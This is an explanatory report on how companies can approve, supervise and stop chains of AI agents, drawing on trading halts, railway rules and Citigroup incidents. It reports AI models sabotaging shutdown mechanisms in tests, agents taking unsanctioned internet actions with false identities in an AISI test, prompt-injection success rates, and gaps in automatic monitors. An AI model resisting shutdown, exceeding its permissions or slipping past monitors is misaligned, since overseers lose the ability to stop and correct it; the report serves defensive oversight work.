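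Across all types of system, 506 of the 632 gaps, or 80 percent, were legal. Of those, 236 involved informational harms, the category that includes much of the fabricated content. If half of these 236 gaps were reclassified as technical, the legal share would fall to 61 percent, and if all of them were, it would fall to 43 percent. The result for agentic systems would hardly change, because only five of their gaps were legal.

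### Chains in the count

Perez compares stop rates by autonomy and type of harm, but he doesn't give a rate for chains in which one machine acts on another's output. A single self-driving car and a group of agents that hand work to one another both count as agentic. His copy of the database dates from May 2026, so it doesn't include the Hugging Face attack. His count is evidence against the idea that autonomous systems are stopped less often, but it doesn't show whether chains are harder to stop than single machines.

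To test that, somebody would have to classify incidents by the number of handoffs and compare chains with single machines that do similar work. Companies would also have to share records of faults they stopped before any harm occurred. A survey asking managers whether they could halt their agents would be a poor substitute, because managers may wrongly believe they can. OpenAI's managers, for example, might well have answered yes before July. The survey would be even less reliable if the firm running it sold software for controlling agents.

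## Approval steps and live supervision in practice

If nobody acts, a chain with a human in the loop waits, but one with a human on the loop keeps going, as OpenAI's tests did after the alert of 27 June. A company can combine the two by holding some actions for approval and letting the rest go ahead under supervision.

### Which actions wait for a person

An approval step starts with a rule about which actions the software must hold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists four triggers from a Singapore government framework: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set. In the invoice chain, the software might apply these triggers by holding any payment above €20,000, any instant transfer, any invoice for three times a supplier's usual amount, and everything from a supplier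 on the finance director's watch list.

According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

If only irreversible actions needed approval, people might see few requests. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude classified 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent. It judged 0.8 percent of them to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. But Claude judged each call separately, so the count can miss steps that do harm only in combination, like the copied invoice rows in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Also, nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can often undo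 a change.

### What the reviewer can answer

Some approval screens offer more than "yes" and "no". LangChain, a software framework for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject an action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who can change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. With an "edit" button, the accountant could correct the account number and still pay the supplier on time. But no agent has checked the corrected order, so a mistyped digit would go straight to the bank. The software should therefore send edited orders through the checks again.

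The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. An invoice can usually wait, so the approval request might pass to a deputy after four hours and lapse at the end of the day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a stricter rule for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews risky actions in place of the user. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If the agent is running without a user to ask, the software ends its process.

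An approval can also go out of date before the software acts on it. If the accountant approves a payment on Monday and the supplier cancels the invoice on Tuesday, a payment agent that acts on Wednesday relies on an outdated check, as one of Amazon's two Enactors did. The software has to check again at the moment of payment that the approval still applies.

### How an approval binds later agents

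In the invoice fraud, the label "approved" didn't specify what it covered. A safer approval names the invoice, the amount, the account and the approver, expires after a set time and works only once. A separate program holds the bank credential and releases an order only if every detail matches the approval. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a similar structure, in which the application pauses at human checkpoints and software outside the agents enforces the limits. The limits hold even if an agent ignores its instructions.

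Delegation can make an unauthorised task look authorised. When one Claude agent gives work to another, the instruction appears where the second agent would normally find the user's request. A reviewer who saw only the second agent's work would conclude that the user had asked for it. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's words are still available for comparison. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the result comes back. If this review finds a problem, auto mode attaches a warning but still delivers the result, so the first agent could ignore the warning.

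Tomašev and colleagues warn that if an agent carries out any instruction its rules don't forbid, it will pass on a small misunderstanding, and every later agent in a long chain may do the same. They want agents to question ambiguous instructions or ask a person to verify them. The common protocols for connecting agents, Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier for systems to work together, but Zhu and Cai conclude that they don't establish trustworthy delegation.

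A reviewer can recognise a danger but read too much into an earlier approval. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automatic reviewer had allowed and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite its history.

### Supervision while the chain runs

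A person on the loop depends on alerts, and an alert about one action may not show its connection to another. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, describes such a problem at Citigroup in May 2018. To move a client's holding from another bank, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the same price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large.

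Staff on the monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent it again. They didn't know about the matching sale, because the trader hadn't told them and their screen didn't link related orders. They noticed the rejected sale only after the closing auction. By then Citigroup had bought 2 million shares without selling any, which pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million. The staff had the time, authority and means to intervene, but they made matters worse because they saw only half of the transaction.

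With a veto window, an action goes ahead unless someone cancels it in time, so this method suits actions that are usually right and harmful to delay. The company can count only working hours so that the window doesn't expire while the office is closed. The cancel button must also work without the agent's cooperation, for example by removing the order from a queue that the agent can't change.

In a batch review, a person examines many actions together. This can reveal patterns that are not visible in single requests, such as 20 small payments to one new account. A random sample is less useful for catching a few bad payments. If 5 of 300 payments are fraudulent and the reviewer opens 30 at random, there is a 59 percent chance of missing all five. Sampling works better for estimating how often the agents make common mistakes.

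Spending and rate limits cap the damage while the supervisor works out what is wrong. If the payment agent can send at most €10,000 a minute, the company could lose up to about €63,000 during a 380-second response. Without a limit, the possible loss depends on the bank balance.

### One approval before the payment

Suppose the company pays 400 invoices a day through the reading, checking and payment agents. It could ask for approval at all three handoffs, or only at the last one, to the bank. It could also have a program flag a tenth of the payments, such as those to new or changed accounts, and ask for approval only for those.

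The table compares these designs using the error rates and median times from Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers at the three handoffs see a short description of the action, while reviewers before the bank see the combined effect of all the steps. The flagging program is assumed to find 80 percent of the bad payments.

| Design | Requests a day | Review time a day | Bad payments stopped | Good payments refused |
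|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description at all three handoffs | 1,200 | 5.4 hours | 45% to 83% | 8% to 23% |
| Combined effect, every payment | 400 | 3.7 hours | 76% | 14% |
| Combined effect, flagged payments only | 40 | 22 minutes | 61% | 1.4% |

The ranges in the first row depend on how often the three reviews miss the same bad payments. If they always miss the same ones, the extra reviews add nothing and the chain stops 45 percent of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, it stops 83 percent (1 − 0.55³), which is better than a single well-informed review. In the invoice chain, reviewers would probably make many of the same mistakes, because none of the short descriptions would show the altered account number.

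Reviewing only flagged payments stops fewer bad ones, but it takes so little time that the company could spend three minutes on each request instead of 33 seconds and still need only two hours a day. Three minutes is long enough to phone a supplier about a changed account, using a number from an older invoice. The other 360 payments could go through a veto window and a spending limit. In the original fraud, the changed account would have triggered a request, and the phone call would probably have exposed the altered invoice.

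An approval just before the payment can catch a mistake by any of the three agents, but it misses harm that happens earlier. If the checking agent emails a confidential contract to the wrong supplier before any payment reaches the approval screen, the company can't retrieve it. The email and the payment are both irreversible, so each needs its own control. The reviewer also wouldn't see a genuine invoice that the checking agent had wrongly rejected.

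A fraudster who knows the rules can avoid triggering an approval request, for example by splitting €48,000 into three invoices of €16,000 to stay below a €20,000 limit. The limit should apply to the total paid to each account over several days. If someone altered the supplier file months ago, the fraudulent account will look familiar to both the flagging program and the reviewer.

### How users supervise a coding agent

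Anthropic's February study of how people supervise Claude Code measures the agent's work in turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

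The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. Someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt, because each request is a chance to say no. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more guidance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, in 32 percent of cases. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

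People were less involved in complex work. In other companies' agents built on Claude, a person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. In Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

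By August, users were approving 97 percent of requests to run a command or take a similar action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. If nearly every request were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve even more than 97 percent, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people do use their judgement when a request concerns the direction of the work, although many may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

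To find out how well people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This decline is stronger evidence for the fatigue explanation than Yan's 11-minute sessions could provide. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so developers protecting their own files might do better.

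### When software reviews the requests

Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 percent. The human check might add more in practice, because people who saw only a few uncertain cases would have less reason to approve requests by habit.

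The automatic reviewer did somewhat worse in an earlier test on actions from real sessions. It missed 17 percent of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. It also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, which is about two an hour for a chain that takes 600 actions an hour. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backwards for somebody who carefully reviews every action.

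Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default for many customers, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. It still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

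The programmer Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but notes that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the research company Trajectory Labs to test such attacks on Claude models and on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of 720 attacks on Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, about 137 succeeded with full access and 42 with OpenAI's automatic review switched on. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but nearly all failed without it too. Automatic review therefore made a much larger difference for OpenAI's model in this test. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

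### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million but typed that value into the field for the number of units. Since one unit was worth roughly $7,650, the system created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms behave in British financial markets, describes what followed.

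At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings. It showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all meant scrolling through about 40 screens. The system allowed the trader to dismiss most of the warnings together without reading them, and the trader did so. The other 65 came from hard blocks, which traders can't override and which stopped $248 billion of the order.

The trader then clicked "OK" in a second window to confirm the remaining total of about $196 billion. This confirmation step was almost exactly what a good design would include. It appeared just before trading, covered the whole order and showed a figure about 3,400 times too large.

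Automatic checks blocked another $7 billion immediately. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. While it ran, other controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. The trader discovered the mistake and, at 9:10, cancelled the remaining orders, after Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A major index of European shares had fallen just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

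The program sold slowly enough to give the trader something like a veto window, though nobody had designed it for that purpose. After 14 minutes, it had sold only 0.7 percent of the $189 billion. A program that sold everything at once would have left almost no time to cancel.

Citigroup also had people on the loop, but they didn't find the mistake. The team that normally watched these orders was short-staffed because of planned leave and had handed the work to another desk at 8:48. That desk didn't pass on any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A separate monitoring team saw only eight alerts because its software had filtered out the rest. It emailed the covering desk at 9:31, more than 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. During the sales, Citigroup staff checked news services to find out why prices were falling.

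An automatic limit on the total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. London had a limit for each company's shares, but at $2 billion it was too high to stop many of the orders. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its trading systems only separately. Following a test order from one system to the next could have shown that an enormous order would pass through several of them.

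### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system, such as a person in the trader's position, may take the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, but the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers rather than a driver. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island.

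Citigroup's trader only partly fits this description. The trader made the original mistake and had a clear chance to correct it, but the warning screen was badly designed and the trader lacked the limit that protected colleagues in New York. Regulators held the company responsible and fined it a total of about £61.6 million for its poor controls. An employee who approves 200 agent actions a day may have a weaker defence, because the log will record a personal decision for each one.

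In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can therefore make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift responsibility onto front-line staff. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

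Anthropic's experiment supports Green's criticism of routine approval. A company that relied on those testers would have had a record of human consent for 86 percent of the dangerous commands. But the result is less informative about selective review, in which people see fewer requests and have more information about each one.

Bengio and colleagues accept that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommend matching the type of oversight to an action's risk and how easily it can be reversed. They say whoever coordinates the agents should oversee the whole chain, and that companies can remove some approval requirements as agents prove reliable. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want stricter controls on irreversible tasks. They add that closely monitoring agents on some high-stakes work may cost more than employing a person to do it.

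A company needs a lot of evidence before it can relax approval for an agent. If an agent completes 100 payments without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 payments without a mistake, and it has to check each one carefully because unchecked payments don't count as evidence. A new model or a change in the agent's instructions can make the earlier record a poor guide, so the company may have to start counting again.

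## Automatic halts and kill switches in practice

Approval steps and supervision let some faults through, so a company also needs a way to stop a chain that is already doing harm. Railways, chemical plants and stock exchanges have used stop mechanisms for decades, with mixed results.

### Four kinds of stop

Perez sorts stops into four kinds, of which the escalator's button is the simplest. Even there, a sudden halt can throw people off balance, so escalators slow gradually for routine stops and halt at once only in an emergency. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Boston's authority ran a campaign about the buttons after the fatal accident of February 2026. The same escalator trapped another rider that July. Somebody stopped it within about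 two minutes, compared with more than twenty in February, but one quick rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked.

A chemical plant can't safely stop all at once. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and cutting the power or closing the wrong valve can release toxic gas or start a runaway reaction. So operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Automatic sensors and valves back them up, and engineers commonly design these so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards a safe state. After a refinery fire in 2012, California set rules that let any refinery employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit order one.

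On a railway, stopping one train endangers the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and lay detonators on the rail. These small charges exploded under the wheels of the next train. The full walk took 15 minutes at three miles an hour. A driver who heard the explosion had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. When FirstEnergy's alarms fell silent in 2003, its operators took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

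On modern trains, the passenger alarm alerts the driver rather than stopping the train directly. If a passenger pulls it between stations, the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoky carriage pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so, and when they saw no response they climbed out onto the track.

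A stop for AI agents, Perez's fourth kind, can involve all these difficulties. The model's developer, the company using the agents and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop only part of the system. Agents may also act to defeat the stop. Perez cites a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran over 100,000 trials and found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs so that they could finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the order to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions than in the user's message. In a different test with realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16 percent of the time, one of the lowest rates among the kinds of misbehaviour tested.

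These rates matter less if stopping the model doesn't require its cooperation. As Perez points out, a model's output does nothing until the surrounding software acts on it. Staff can therefore stop an agent by cancelling its credentials or cutting its connections, whatever the model writes, unless it has obtained other credentials or another way to connect.

### When stopping causes harm

Stopping a machine can disable a safeguard that depends on it. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, a town in Quebec. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and just before one in the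 morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

A payment chain would have a similar weakness if the payment agent released invoices whenever the checking agent failed to answer. Switching off the checking agent would then release every unchecked invoice. A queue that holds each invoice until somebody releases it is safer, because the hold doesn't depend on another program running.

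Some systems have to finish what they are doing before they stop. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". An agent halfway through moving supplier records between two databases may also need to complete or undo the move. A company should list such exceptions in advance, because almost any task can look worth finishing to someone reluctant to interrupt it.

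### Stopping a chain of agents

The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, and formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Much of the advice concerns preparations that make an emergency stop easier. In the invoice chain, such a stop would have seven parts.

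Staff start by blocking new payments at the program that holds the bank credential. This program rejects every new order and signals to the other programs that the stop is deliberate, so that they don't call a backup. New invoices wait in the queue. Blocking payments there is quicker than switching off three agents, and an agent still running can no longer pay anyone through that program.

Next, staff cancel the agents' credentials, including open sessions and keys that agents have passed to each other. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the Centre recommends giving each agent its own identity and keeping its credentials valid for as short a time as practical. A separate program can add a credential to each request so the agent never holds it. Short lifetimes limit the damage if somebody forgets to cancel a key. With a spending limit of €10,000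 a minute, a stolen key that expires after 15 minutes could cost the company €150,000, while one that lasts a day could cost €14.4 million. The treasurer needs a separate credential for sending cancellations to the bank, or this step would lock the treasurer out too.

Staff then cut the network links that connect the agents to other systems and to the model. Without the model, an agent can't make new decisions, but a script it has already started may keep running, so staff have to cut both sets of links. The Centre recommends blocking connections by default and permitting only the necessary ones, which leaves fewer to cut in an emergency. Its scale for network restrictions has four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, where the model runs on local machines.

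Instructions already sent are the most urgent, because some orders may be seconds from becoming irreversible. A second employee should contact the bank while the first blocks new actions. The company also has to find scheduled tasks and work that its agents have delegated to other companies' systems. Gulf News warns that a dashboard showing no activity can make the problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

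Staff should preserve the evidence before anyone deletes or rebuilds a machine. When OpenAI rebuilt its shared software store in July 2026, it also wiped the message board that would have shown how its agents were cooperating. The Centre wants companies to keep the agents' transcripts alongside independent logs of network traffic and access, if possible in a form nobody can alter. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* suggests recording the agent's task, the limit it crossed, how people contained it and the effects that followed. These records would also help other organisations compare incidents, including the near misses that accident investigations leave out.

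Reversing the effects takes longer, and the order of the steps matters here too. If an agent has changed account numbers in the supplier file, staff have to correct the file before they repeat any payments, or they could send more money to the fraudster.

The company should restart the chain only when somebody has shown that the fault is gone. The 737 MAX grounding had no end date. Regulators lifted it after 20 months, and each aircraft needed specified corrections before it could fly again. OpenAI instead let its tests resume two days after it found the problem, before staff understood it. Gulf News advises companies to agree in advance who may approve a restart. The Centre suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people can watch, which would also suit a restart. A company that retires its agents instead could follow the Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum*,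 which calls for government agencies to securely shut down both each agent and the computers that ran it.

### Testing the stop

A company can run a drill to test whether its shutdown controls work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent has lost its access and stopped acting. It argues that organisations should run the drill before giving agents access to any system, and should test agents as a team. Team testing matters because some agents can keep working after others stop, as many of OpenAI's agents did after the main coordinators had stopped.

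Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a drill for companies that run communications networks. An employee assigns a test agent several harmless, simulated changes, including a queued message to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

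The invoice company could do the same with one-cent payments to an account it owns. It would press the stop while some orders were waiting, some were at the bank and one was with a backup agent. The bank statement would show which payments got through, and the time of the last one would show how long the stop took to work. The company could then use that figure as the "time to take effect" in the timing condition instead of guessing.

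Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical failure that such a drill should detect. A military officer suspends a system's authority to redirect shipments, and the screen confirms the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through another service. The article also recommends that armed forces show they can continue essential work without the AI. A company that can't pay its suppliers without its agents will hesitate to stop them, so the drill should include paying a few urgent invoices by hand.

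Passing a few drills is only weak evidence that a stop is reliable. After 20 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Announced drills also don't test the decision to stop. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, and they train for it. But according to research that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3 percent of such approaches. A company could test this decision by sending its staff a realistic alert without warning and measuring how long they take to use the stop.

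The *Incident Report* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes a fairly quick stop. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test of AI agents. Staff ended the test runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent had created false identities to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected the code.

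OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours after their alert of 19 July to begin stopping tests. AISI responded much faster, although its response time of an hour doesn't include the period before anyone noticed the transfers. The agents had already contacted outsiders before the stop, so it limited further harm but didn't prevent the first unsanctioned actions.

### How trading halts work

Stock exchanges have a longer record of automatic stops. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, all share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20 percent limit applies.

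A single share can collapse while the index hardly moves, so after the Flash Crash regulators added price bands for individual shares. For most shares in large companies, the band for most of the day extends 5 percent above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes. The 15-second wait allows a brief mistake to be corrected without a halt.

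Other rules require trading firms to stop bad orders themselves. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to check orders before they reach it. Brokers must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, even when the orders come from a customer's program. The rule was in force when Knight Capital's server failed in 2012, and Knight became the first firm the SEC charged under it.

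In the European Union, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires algorithmic trading firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they use. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so they can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest. Automatic alerts must reach monitoring staff within five seconds of a problem. But the kill function can't undo completed trades, such as those Citigroup made before its trader cancelled the mistaken order in 2022.

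### Too many halts in one morning

On 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Asia and Europe, the price bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 American shares and funds, an average of 2.7 each, according to a research note by SEC staff. Most of the halts involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves.

Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning they often couldn't, because some of the shares had halted or hadn't yet opened. One large S&P 500 fund fell as much as 26 percent, while another never fell more than about 8 percent. Each halt worked as designed, but in combination they separated prices that normally move together. The exchanges later changed the reopening procedure so that a pause continues if the reopening price would be too far from the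 last price.

Individual trading firms caused a similar problem when they paused trading during the Flash Crash. The invoice company risks the same kind of mismatch if it halts its checking agent but leaves its payment agent running. It should stop interdependent parts at the same time, or at least start with the part that takes irreversible steps.

### China's four days and America's four halts

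China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016. A move of 5 percent in the CSI 300 index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent ended it for the day. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the regulator suspended it from 8 January.

| Date | Market | First halt | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1997 | United States | 2:36 p.m., Dow down 350 points (4.5%) | Fell to the 550-point limit (7.1%) in 24 minutes; market closed early |
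| 4 January 2016 | China | 1:12 p.m., down 5% | Fell to 7% in about six minutes; market closed early |
| 7 January 2016 | China | 9:42 a.m., down 5% | Fell to 7% in about two minutes; market closed early |
| 9 March 2020 | United States | 9:34 a.m., down 7% | Ended the day down 7.6% |
| 12 March 2020 | United States | 9:35 a.m., down 7% | Ended the day down 9.5% |
| 16 March 2020 | United States | 9:30 a.m., down 7% | Ended the day down 12.0% |
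| 18 March 2020 | United States | 12:56 p.m., down 7% | Ended the day down 5.2% |

On 4 January the Chinese index took 132 minutes of trading to fall 5 percent, then lost another 2 points in about six minutes, roughly nine times as fast. The fall may already have been speeding up before the pause, so the rule may not explain all of the acceleration. But anyone who wanted to sell knew that the market would close if the index fell another 2 points, so they had a strong reason to hurry. Investors also had reasons to sell apart from the rule, since Chinese shares fell sharply later in January without it, including a drop of about 6 percent on the 26th.

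In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the American system left a wider gap between halts. After the first halt, the index could fall another 6 percentage points before the second, which would also last only 15 minutes, and the market never fell that far. If America had used China's 2-point gap and closed the market after a 9 percent fall, trading would have ended early on at least 12 and 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the four halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. However, its members had helped design and run the system, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it.

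### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

Economists call the rush to trade before a halt the "magnet effect". Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024) model it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Their market has two groups of investors, and the more optimistic group borrows to hold more shares. If the price reaches the limit, trading ends for the day and borrowers can't reduce their risk, so they sell some shares beforehand. Prices become more volatile as they near the limit, which makes a halt more likely. The paper finds support for these predictions in market data. It also finds that a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading is sensible risk sharing and how much is misguided speculation.

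In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991), Greenwald and Stein offer a different theory of why a pause can help. They argue that buyers hold back in a crash because they can't tell what price they will pay when their order goes through. A pause lets them see how many others want to trade and place orders with more confidence. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash fits this account, since buyers returned while trading was stopped.

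In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) used order records from the Nasdaq exchange and found evidence that pauses interrupted price trends and helped prices reflect new information. Afterwards, however, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. The results also suggest that traders behave differently when they expect a pause.

On this evidence, a short pause with plenty of room before the next limit is safer than one followed closely by a shutdown for the day. The same could be true inside a company. If managers know that all payments will stop for the week once spending reaches €1 million, they have a reason to submit invoices early, and the company will reach the limit sooner. An AI agent that knows the limit and has a task to finish might do the same. A brief pause for review at €800,000 would give people less reason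 to hurry.

### What carries over to AI agents

An exchange can halt a market because every trade on it passes through the exchange's own system. AI agents' actions don't all pass through one system. An agent may send an email through one company, pay through another and change a file on a third company's server, and nobody sees all three actions. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut off at a single point.

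But a company can create a common point for its own agents by sending all their consequential actions through one program. Like a small exchange, this program can set limits for each agent, check each action and halt everything. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a product like this called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but a buyer should test that in a drill.

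The trigger for an automatic stop is harder to copy. An exchange only has to measure a price, but no single number shows that an agent is behaving dangerously. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring, tested ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, caught 8 every time, missed 20 every time and caught the other 12 only sometimes. An automatic halt that relied on this monitor alone would have failed to stop half the attacks in all ten trials. Simple limits on spending, deletions or new recipients work more like a price band, because they can stop an agent without anyone having to judge its intentions.

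### A universal switch or many local ones

A model provider has the closest thing to a market-wide halt. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts, and Fable 5 returned worldwide only on 1 July. The withdrawal showed that a provider can stop a model for all its customers at once, but it affected everyone who relied on the models, most of whom had nothing to do with the government's concern. Unlike an exchange, which knows the state of its market when it halts trading, a model provider doesn't know which of its customers' agents are halfway through a task.

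A provider's switch also does not stop copies of a model that other organisations run themselves, as Gulf News points out. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security suggested extending control to the hardware, with AI chips that work only with a valid licence. Cancelling the licence would stop whatever ran on them. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but they would need much better protection against tampering, and countries would have to cooperate to get the technology into every advanced chip.

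Popovski, an adviser at the Governance Institute of Australia, has a different objection to "big red button" thinking. He thinks it distracts from the more important work of preventing agents from acting badly and deciding who is responsible for them. That is a fair criticism of a company that buys a switch and does nothing else, but most of the preparation for stopping an agent well also helps prevent harm. An agent with few permissions, short-lived credentials and a spending limit can do less harm before anyone stops it and leaves less to shut down afterwards.

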